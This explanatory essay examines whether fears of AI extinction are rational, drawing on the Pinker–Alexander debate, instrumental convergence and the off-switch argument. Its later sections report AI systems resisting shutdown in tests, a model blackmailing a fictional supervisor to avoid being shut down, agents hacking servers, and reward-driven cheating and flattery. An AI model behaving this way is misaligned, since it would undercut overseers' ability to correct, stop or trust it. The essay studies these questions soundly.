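# Whether fears of AI extinction are rational, and whether collective caution can hold under competition

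## What is in dispute?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster from which humanity never recovers. An essay in Prospect traces the idea through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sceptics argue that people who fear AI read human motives into machines, and that nobody would build or hand power to a system that could destroy them. The other side replies that a machine can be dangerous without humanlike motives, and that rivals may take risks they would all refuse if they could decide together.

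This argument became front-page news in September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes the thread at length.

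The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' stock vests after six, so he left with no Anthropic shares to promote. He also told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His account is therefore much better evidence of what his colleagues believe and what drives them than of whether they are right.

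Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the figure is his own, not the company's, and he later said that the risk from current models is low. Coxon likewise told CNN that today's models could hack into things and damage infrastructure but could not cause extinction. Their concern is about systems that nobody has built yet. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

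Other commentators called all this a panic. Michael Hiltzik used the phrase "full-blown panic" in his Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), and Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argued that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the threats AI poses. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, was kinder to Coxon, defending him against smears and treating the thread as good evidence of what people at the two companies think. But he did not think their technical skill gave them special knowledge of how a species might die out.

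The dispute continued into the winter, chiefly between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and wrote an open letter instead, and Alexander replied with his own. Pinker continued the argument in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which notes that Alexander had put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

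### What the words mean

Much of the confusion comes from people using one word for several outcomes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that developers think their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad" results, as LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported. A good deal can hide in that phrase. Four outcomes need separating:

- Extinction: every human being dies.
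- AI takeover: AI systems gain lasting control over what happens to humanity, against human wishes. Extinction is one possible result. A humanity that survives without any say in its future is another.
- Loss of control: people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, whether or not it then takes over. A program that slips out of its test environment, and that its developers then switch off, has not got this far.
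- Lesser catastrophe: grave harm short of all these, such as an engineered disease that kills millions or an attack that brings down a country's power supply.

Evidence for a milder outcome is only weak evidence for a worse one. Marcus presses this point hardest. He writes that even if superintelligent machines were trying to take over, somebody would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every last person, and he has never seen anyone do it well. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, attempts such an explanation. In one of its two endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and then hunts the survivors with drones. The fact that the biological weapons leave survivors gives some idea of how much more extinction requires than even a very large massacre.

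Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. It matters more as systems gain freedom to act. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* contrasts a chatbot that only answers questions, and so has few ways to go wrong, with an agent that can browse the internet, run code and work through a task with little supervision. A misaligned agent may very competently do something nobody wanted, without being malicious or even faulty in the ordinary sense.

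A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so the label passes to new systems every few months. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but AI may not need to be that capable to be dangerous. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that a system could become dangerous by surpassing people in enough fields, even if not in all.

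The last term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic itself said that the full version, with systems building their own successors, might raise the risk of humans losing control. This possibility is why people who think today's models are harmless can still dread the next few years. On their account, frontier models speed up AI research, the research produces superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, people lose control, and AI takeover and perhaps extinction follow. A sceptic can dispute any of these steps.

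### When a fear is rational

"Irrational" can mean at least three things here, and critics of the AI fear often pass from one to another without saying so.

A fear can be rational because the belief behind it fits the evidence, and the argument over Hubinger's 10% is about rationality in this sense. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research institute, told readers to treat such figures as "prophecies" because each rests on untestable assumptions about how events unfold; Hiltzik quotes him with approval. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likewise complains that people are putting probabilities on things for which they have no framework. That complaint seems fair, but if nobody has grounds for 10%, it is not obvious that anyone has grounds for a number close to zero.

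A fear can also be too strong or too weak for the belief behind it. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure and feels nothing fears too little, while someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and can't sleep fears too much. Strictly, calling a fear "panic" means that it is too strong for the belief. Polling suggests that most people may instead feel too little concern for what they believe. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi, relays figures from the pollster David Shor showing that 64% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival, yet they ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. The question asked what AI *could* do, which is easy to agree with, so the gap between belief and concern may be smaller than it looks.

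Finally, a fear can be rational in the sense that acting on it does more good than harm. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, grants that AI is dangerous but objects that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Marcus similarly says that a decade of doom talk has mainly made the frontier companies richer, since investors treat warnings of godlike power as a sales pitch. Fear can also lead to violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk, and that the campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack. Such an attack is indefensible whether the risk of extinction is 50% or nil. Equally, a mistaken fear could do some good, for instance if it got companies to test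 their systems more carefully.

### The argument and the replies to it

Few sceptics make the whole case at once, but its parts fit together roughly like this:

1. An AI system would need motives of its own to harm humanity, and it has none.
2. Even if an AI system could be dangerous, people would notice, and would decline to build it or to give it power.
3. So the fear of AI takeover or extinction is irrational.

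TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* states premise 1 most bluntly, arguing that a language model cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind. Pinker has a subtler version. He thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, according to a summary of his letter in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Such claims make up the projection argument, which holds that people fear AI because they wrongly attribute human drives to it.

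The usual reply is that machines have no malice but don't need it to do harm. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Jesse Singal gives the standard example of an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything into paperclips, including people, without any malice toward them. The dispute is then over whether a system that pursues a goal needs anything more to do harm on a large scale, and calling the goal a "motive" or refusing to doesn't settle that.

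Premise 2 is the caution premise. Hiltzik comes close to it when he writes that humans are capable of controlling AI systems "if they bother to do so", though much depends on that condition. Coxon's thread disputed this premise. He claimed that his former colleagues at Anthropic understand the stakes very well but carry on because they are "locked in a race to get there first" and trust no one else to act responsibly. If he is right, recognizing the danger isn't enough. The premise requires collective caution, meaning restraint by all the actors who could cause the harm, so caution by one company would not satisfy it.

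These replies are independent of each other, because the paperclip machine is about what an AI system would do once built and Coxon's account of the race is about how companies behave. Someone could think that machine motives are a fantasy and still consider the companies reckless, or think that superintelligence would be lethal but that governments will stop it in time.

The sceptic is also in a stronger position than the numbered list suggests, because either premise would be enough on its own. Nobody needs to be cautious if no AI system could ever come to act against humanity, and it doesn't matter what a system would have done if people reliably hold back, so the worried side has to rebut both premises. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 90% sure of each premise and treats them as independent. The chance that both are false is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. This is an upper limit on the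 probability of takeover by this route, since a good deal more must go wrong afterwards. But the premises may well not be independent. A system that hid its aims would defeat both premise 1 and the "people would notice" part of premise 2, and if the two premises always failed together, the upper limit would rise to 10%.

Refuting both premises would still not settle how likely extinction is. Showing that a machine could cause a disaster without malice establishes only that such a disaster is possible. Even if companies would race toward a dangerous system, the system they end up with might not be dangerous, or might be dangerous but unable to kill everyone. Premise 1 also has a gap, because it covers only harm that an AI system does on its own account. It does not cover a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, since the terrorist supplies the motive, and Pinker, for one, takes bioterrorism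 seriously.

The camps in this dispute had partly formed before 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) found an emerging conflict of identity in the reaction, between people concerned with AI's existing social effects and those concerned with future risks.

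The most worried camp includes Alexander, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think extinction is a serious prospect unless AI development slows or stops. Many people inside the companies share the fear and keep building, though some of their leaders have called for a slower pace. Pinker and those who agree with him think AI poses real but manageable hazards that call for careful safety engineering and independent oversight. Ball and the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, whom the Prospect essay quotes, think talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harm and corporate power. Lind would mostly leave the matter to existing law.

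Some people fit none of these camps. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he supports a pause in AI development. He is relatively unworried about extinction by a rogue superintelligence, but he worries about a handful of companies having extremely powerful AI while the public grows steadily weaker relative to them.

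## Is the fear of AI takeover a projection of human motives?

Pinker makes the projection argument most fully in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. The introduction to the chapter repeats his 2015 remark that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He acknowledged that history has had despots, but said natural selection produced them by shaping testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate.

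In the chapter, Pinker argues that the fear of subjugation confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans are intelligent and also want to dominate rivals and amass resources, because they evolved through competition. People see how humans have treated animals, and how technologically advanced societies have treated weaker ones, and expect a smarter machine to treat us the same way. On his account, they assume that a machine with intelligence would also have human goals.

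Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made a similar case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in the 2019 article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that the drive for dominance evolved in social animals, which benefit from high rank, and that intelligence does not produce it. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary and show no wish to dominate others.

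Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI system would take over only if it had some goal that taking over serves.
2. Humans have such goals because of how they evolved. Intelligence alone would not have given them any.
3. AI systems did not evolve that way, and their goals are whatever their builders put in.
4. Builders have no reason to put in a wish to dominate.
5. So there is no reason to expect a takeover, and people who expect one are reading human history into machines.

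The argument's last step also includes a diagnosis of where the fear comes from, but the diagnosis adds no support of its own, so the case has to rest on what the argument claims about machines. The novelist Ted Chiang offered a different diagnosis in 2017, when he wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had imagined AI as a ruthless corporation, a devil in their own image. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that anyone can find resemblances like this between a fear and the people who hold it. He parodied the method by claiming that physicists imagine stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists help their departments suck up a university's money. Pinker sees a male primate in the fear of AI while Chiang sees a company, and that disagreement doesn't help the diagnosis either.

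### Goals and intelligence

The standard reply to Pinker starts from a point of agreement. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could in principle care only about counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi.

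Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is very close to Pinker's claim that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". Pinker concludes from this idea that a clever machine need not become a tyrant, and Bostrom that it need not become kind. Both are right, but the thesis concerns only what is possible, so it can't be used to estimate how likely either outcome is. Predicting what a real system will pursue requires looking at how its developers made it.

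Some people doubt that intelligence and goals are so independent in practice. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but thinks it would take some effort to separate such intelligence from everything else that normally comes with it. He also remarks that he can probably deviate from his own programming only slightly more than the paperclip machine can. In other words, even a mind that fully understands its goals may have no reason to drop them.

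The premise that developers choose an AI's goals is weaker than it looks. It fits a chess program, whose programmers write down what counts as winning, but it fits a modern language model badly, because developers train the model by rewarding some outputs over others and then find out what it has learned. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* lists the idea that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals" among the mostly or entirely false pillars of the doomers' case. Spontaneous goals do sound implausible, but ordinary training can produce goals that nobody intended. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, a game-playing agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Nobody had given the agent the goal of running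 right, but throughout training, running right had also led to the coin.

Alexander gives much the same answer, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange. In its account, he holds that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended, by generalizing wrongly or by finding shortcuts to reward. But an unintended goal, such as running right, can be harmless. Those who fear takeover need a further argument for why unintended goals would lead to it, and instrumental convergence is supposed to supply that argument.

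### The robot that fetches coffee

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give reasons to pursue the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a goal-seeking system will tend to protect itself, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it, which is much weaker than an instinct. Bostrom's 2012 paper gives a similar list. The writer Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, stresses that the thesis requires only "competence aimed at a goal", and not that a machine become conscious or want to dominate.

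Clark also gives an everyday example of the puzzle about motives. ChatGPT kept ending its replies to him with teasers for the next topic. When he asked why it wanted to keep talking, it said "want" was a figure of speech but there was "optimization pressure" behind the habit. A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence of how OpenAI trained it, but the teasers could lengthen a conversation whether or not anything in the system wanted them to.

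The clearest case comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of the leading textbook on AI (mentioned in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his *Human Compatible*). He asks us to imagine a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else counts. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it goes straight to the coffee machine, the coffee arrives 90% of the time, so the expected score is 0.9. If it disables its off switch first, and doing so doesn't otherwise affect the delivery, the coffee always arrives and the expected score is 1. A robot that picks the plan with the higher expected score will disable the switch.

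The robot's score contains no term for survival, so staying on matters only because a robot that is off delivers no coffee. In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, Russell added to the example a button that switches off the *person*. The best plan for getting coffee then includes pressing it, although the robot has no hatred, wish for power or survival instinct.

So much for the claim that only a dominance drive could set a machine against people. But the result rests on several assumptions, and small changes to the numbers can reverse it:

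| Version of the task | Leave the switch alone | Disable it first | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling costs nothing | 0.90 | 1.00 | Disable |
| Disabling wastes time, so 15% of coffees never arrive | 0.90 | 0.85 | Leave alone |
| Designers deduct 0.2 for tampering | 0.90 | 0.80 | Leave alone |

The robot also has to plan by comparing possible futures, and its picture of the world has to include the switch, the person and the effect of tampering. A robot vacuum cleaner that just reacts to whatever is in front of it doesn't make that comparison.

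LeCun disputed the deduction that a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off. He thought only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and that in any case the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee. Russell answers that such safeguards have loopholes. For example, a robot that loses points for touching its switch can still lock the kitchen door to keep people from reaching it. He compares the problem to tax law, where legislators have tried for centuries to write rules that clever people with an incentive can't get around. That comparison seems right for a system much more capable than its designers, but rather less apt for other systems.

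There is another way out, which Russell helped to find. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Russell among them, showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a robot can have a reason to *keep* its off switch if it is unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that fetching the coffee is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because the owner's doctor has forbidden coffee. The owner knows which. The robot's options are then:

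- Disable the switch and fetch the coffee: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Leave the decision to the owner, who stops it only when the coffee would do harm: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is better because the owner's decision whether to switch the robot off gives it information about what the owner wants. The advantage shrinks if the robot becomes more certain of what the owner wants or if the owner makes mistakes. With these numbers, the value of deferring falls to 2 if the owner makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, in either direction. Above that error rate, the robot does better by ignoring the owner. The off-switch result therefore describes a way to design a machine that defers to its owner, but nobody has shown that current training methods produce such machines.

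Clark objects to the assumption that a machine would rank plans by their outcomes. When other participants in a seminar on alignment told him that this sort of reasoning was inevitable, he answered with Kant, who thought that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. A robot that treats "do not tamper with the switch" as a rule would never weigh it against getting the coffee. Whether training can instil a rule that firmly is an open question, but the objection shows that instrumental convergence applies to one sort of agent rather than to all intelligent agents.

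Even in the first row of the table, the robot is far from taking over the world, since its goal is one cup of coffee and it faces only one switch. Bostrom replies that a system can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so even a modest goal leaves some reason to gather more resources and check again. That is true, but the reason may be very weak. If seizing the building raises the chance of coffee from 99.9% to 99.99%, any appreciable downside or risk outweighs the gain. The argument is stronger for goals with no natural stopping point, like making as much money as possible.

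### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to state instrumental convergence mathematically. They use a Markov decision process, a simple model in which an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. An optimal policy is the way of acting that collects the most reward over time. They define a state's power as, roughly, how much reward the agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They then ask how many reward functions would lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown.

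Suppose, for example, that an agent can either switch off for good or go through a door, behind which it can settle permanently in state A, B or C. The rewards for the four outcomes are 4, 3, 2 and 1, but we don't know which outcome gets which, so there are 24 possible assignments. Switching off is optimal only in the 6 assignments that give it the 4. In the other 18, the agent does best by going through the door. With a thousand states behind the door, switching off would be best in only one case in 1,001. The theorem extends this to any environment with suitable symmetries, provided the agent cares enough about the long run. Under those conditions, whatever the initial rewards are, at least half of the ways of reshuffling them make it optimal to keep the larger set of options open.

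That result is real and assumes nothing about dominance, but it leaves out almost everything else. It counts reward functions, and training doesn't select one at random. Developers try hard to pick unusual ones, and if they manage to give the top reward to switching off on request, the other 18 assignments are irrelevant. The result also describes optimal agents, which real systems are not. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed that condition, but Turner has since objected to people who cite the original theorem as if it described trained systems. Finally, nobody opposes the agent in the model, and it keeps its options open by going through a door, which counts as power in the technical sense but harms no one.

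The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow went further in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposed that an agent's desires had come about at random and used decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He found that such an agent would be biased towards preserving its present desires, as Bostrom had said, towards choices that give it more choices later, and towards choices that leave less to chance. The last bias arises because a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, and an average is rarely the highest value among many options. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

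David Thorstad, another philosopher, argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems of this type face five challenges. Elsewhere he has made the simpler point that advocates of instrumental convergence mostly argue that resources would help with many goals, which is a different claim from saying that an agent will pursue them, or that it will pursue enough of them to disempower humanity permanently. Money is also useful for nearly every human purpose, but most people stop well short of trying to own everything.

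Gallow's result could also understate the tendency in the systems people are actually building, because it assumes random desires, and companies don't want agents with random goals. They want agents that can finish long, difficult tasks despite obstacles, and being stopped or running out of computing power is almost by definition an obstacle for such an agent. I don't think either side can get much further with theorems, because the answer depends on what training produces.

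### Is intelligence one quantity that can keep growing?

Pinker shifted his emphasis from motives to intelligence in his open letter of September 2026. The first of the letter's four arguments, as quoted in a reply by his opponent Alexander, is that doomers treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI and then to an omniscient superintelligence. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He had called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets" in the *Possible Minds* chapter.

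Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will be more intelligent than humans. He says his argument needs no more philosophy than that. For those who want more, he points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, in primates and in comparisons between species. The pattern seems to hold for AI models too. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, on tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering.

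Alexander also borrows from a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, purporting to prove that machines can never be larger than humans because every object is big in some ways and small in others. A snake, for example, is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is simply bigger than a person, and Alexander thinks "intelligent" is likewise vague only in close cases. He admits that today's AI is still a close case, better than humans at many things and worse at others. If it keeps improving, he expects it eventually to pass us even at what it does relatively badly.

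Pinker's past forecasts about AI do not help his case. In 2019 he wrote that AI systems succeeded only where no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning" was needed. Alexander recalls that in 2022 the two argued over whether bigger models would stop failing at sums like adding one trophy to two trophies, and that in 2023 Pinker doubted the technology would improve exponentially. Models now do research mathematics. According to IT之家, Pinker has conceded in the letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

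Alexander has the stronger argument on whether AI systems will surpass people across most mental tasks, since the trend can continue even if "intelligence" doesn't name a single substance. But the 80% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. It describes how models differ from one another, and they differ largely in how much computing and data went into them, which raises many scores at once. It doesn't show where the trend will flatten. Alexander agrees that it will flatten somewhere, and says only that we have no reason to expect this to happen at the human level. Benchmarks also don't measure everything a takeover would require, such as keeping an enormous secret or running a supply chain.

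Two of Pinker's points hold up. The first is that knowledge has to come from contact with the world. A system that thinks a million times faster than a chemist still has to wait for the reaction, so speed alone doesn't take a system from being smarter than us to being able to do anything. The second is that extra intelligence can bring diminishing returns. Richard Hanania had written an article on this, which led to the email exchange with Pinker that he published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Nobody can forecast next year's weather day by day, and doubling the forecaster's intelligence wouldn't change that much. We don't know how far politics, war and engineering resemble the weather. But a system could outmanoeuvre people without being omniscient, as Cortés did, if it had a large enough advantage at the things that matter.

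### "Artificially stupid"

Pinker's other main argument is against the paperclip machine. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces, he says that a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid". In his *Possible Minds* chapter, he calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require humans clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but dim enough to misunderstand a simple request. He writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", rather than something engineers might forget to add to it, and he thinks the same of working out what a speaker means. In the September letter, Pinker stands by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and begins with this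 one.

Part of this argument has held up. Unlike the genie in old stories, modern language models don't take every request literally. If you ask one to maintain the water level behind a dam, it will readily tell you that you wouldn't want it to flood the town. Fears that depend on a superintelligence failing to understand what people meant are probably unwarranted.

But a system can understand a wish without acting on it. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, as Pinker says, then an absurd goal doesn't make a system stupid. The paperclip machine might know exactly what its makers had in mind and still carry on, much as people know that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction and use contraception anyway. If intelligence instead includes a disposition to serve the many goals that people have, then a smart system does come with goals, and Pinker can no longer argue that being smart is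 not the same as wanting something. He needs the first definition to answer the fear of a tyrannical robot and the second to answer the fear of the paperclip machine, and I can't see how he can keep both.

He could say that "stupid" describes the product and not the mind, because a machine that ignored everything except paperclips would be a terrible piece of engineering. That is fair, but it turns the argument into a claim about engineers. His fuller wording is that such a system is "unlike anything a technologically sophisticated society would ever invent and empower". This is the caution premise, and whether it holds depends on how companies behave.

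Even an objective less absurd than making paperclips can be too narrow. Russell has long pointed out that when a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some features of the world, it will often push the other features to extreme values if that gains it anything on the objective. In the dam example, if the score depends only on the water level, the system will flood the town if that keeps the level one centimetre closer to the target. To prevent this, the score would have to include the town and everything else that matters, but that list is long and nobody has written it down. A system with fifty goals is safer than a system with one, but it can still do terrible harm to anything those goals leave out.

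Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 economics Nobel laureate, describes something like this in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. Yet he thinks the leading companies are producing a "distorted intelligence", because their training relentlessly optimizes for narrow measures such as user approval, task completion and test scores. The results include cheating, overconfidence and flattery. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July were, as Singal puts it, single-minded in pursuit of their task. These failures fall far short of extinction, but they suggest that a sophisticated society can build systems that pursue a poor measure with great skill, which Pinker meant to rule out with the word "stupid".

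### A brain in a vat

Pinker also has an argument that doesn't depend on motives. He wrote in 2019 that even an AI with a will to power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because it would need people to build its processors, power supply and robots. According to Robbins, Pinker returned to the point in the 2026 exchange, treating the machine's reliance on human chips and electricity as insurance against apocalypse. Alexander replied that people will hand the power over.

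The *AI 2027* scenario, which Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay, is a useful test of whether the fear of AI takeover projects human motives. As Pinker relates it, the AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and raises the stock market to twenty times today's level. For about three months it expands around humans, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and it kills them only when it finds them "too much of an impediment". Pinker thinks this is wildly improbable, but the AI in the scenario doesn't act like an alpha male, since it kills humans for their land and has no interest in rank.

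LeCun's example of orangutans also supports this point. Orangutans have no wish to dominate anybody, but they are critically endangered, mainly because people wanted timber and palm oil from the land where they lived, rather than because people felt a need to dominate them.

People can cut the power to today's AI systems, which is close to a decisive constraint on them. The strength of that constraint depends on how much control people give away, and they might give it away simply because the systems seemed trustworthy and made them rich. The argument would then again be about human caution rather than machine psychology.

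### Which premises hold up

The evolutionary premise is the strongest. Dominance in humans has an evolutionary history, and high intelligence alone is no reason to expect it in a machine. But language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about people who fear death and want power, so they could pick up human-looking motives by imitation, without any evolution. Attributing human drives to them would then be less of a mistake than Pinker supposes. AI systems also face a kind of competition. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies will keep and copy the systems that do best in the market, and that this may favour selfish traits. That is speculative, and buyers can also select for obedience, as breeders did with dogs.

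The weakest premise is that builders decide what goals their systems have. Builders decide what to reward, and the agent that ran past the coin shows that a system can learn a different goal from the one they intended. It is therefore little reassurance that no builder would put in a wish to dominate, even though that is true. The coffee robot has a reason to resist being switched off even without such a wish, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

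The opening premise, that a system would take over only if it had a goal that taking over serves, is correct. It would not be very reassuring if almost any goal would do, but critics of instrumental convergence have shown that not just any goal will. The system must plan a long way ahead, care about an outcome more than about the rules, and find that resistance takes little effort and is likely to succeed. Russell's coffee robot can meet these conditions on paper because he designed the example that way, but people have to test whether a real system meets them.

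## Have AI systems behaved in the ways people fear?

In tests in 2025 and 2026, AI systems resisted shutdown, blackmailed a fictional supervisor, broke into another company's servers and tried to trick strangers into running malicious code. Some of the targets were real. These cases are better evidence than any theorem of what trained systems will do, but it is much harder to tell why the systems behaved this way.

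### Staged tests

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for AI agents that choose harmful means while working on a task. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

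A model can choose to harm someone to stay in operation, at least in fiction. But the researchers had placed the threat and the means of blackmail together. Claude may have been protecting its work, protecting itself, or just completing a familiar plot, and we can't tell which from one scenario.

Later re-tests haven't settled the question. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about a prompting method for ethical reasoning, re-ran the blackmail scenario along with one in which the model could leak confidential files to a competitor. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit the length limit before the model reached a decision, apparently while it was refusing. But the blackmail story was famous by 2026, and a model could have learned the right answer from published accounts of it. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and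 less public scenarios.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a much more mundane test, which makes it more informative about motives. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

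Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they explained that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind researchers then explicitly told three leading models to comply with the shutdown by carrying on and requesting the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they were being shut down so that people could wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A system that wanted to survive should have resisted harder when given that reason. It seems more likely that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to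 accept shutdown, and gave too much weight to finishing when the shutdown instruction was unclear.

Thorstad adds that a model that kept doing maths would have harmed nobody, that this was one study of one task, and that the resistance that remained after clear instructions came mostly from one model out of thirteen. These points are fair, but the most capable models had the highest rates of resistance, which is worrying if capabilities keep rising.

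### The attack on Hugging Face

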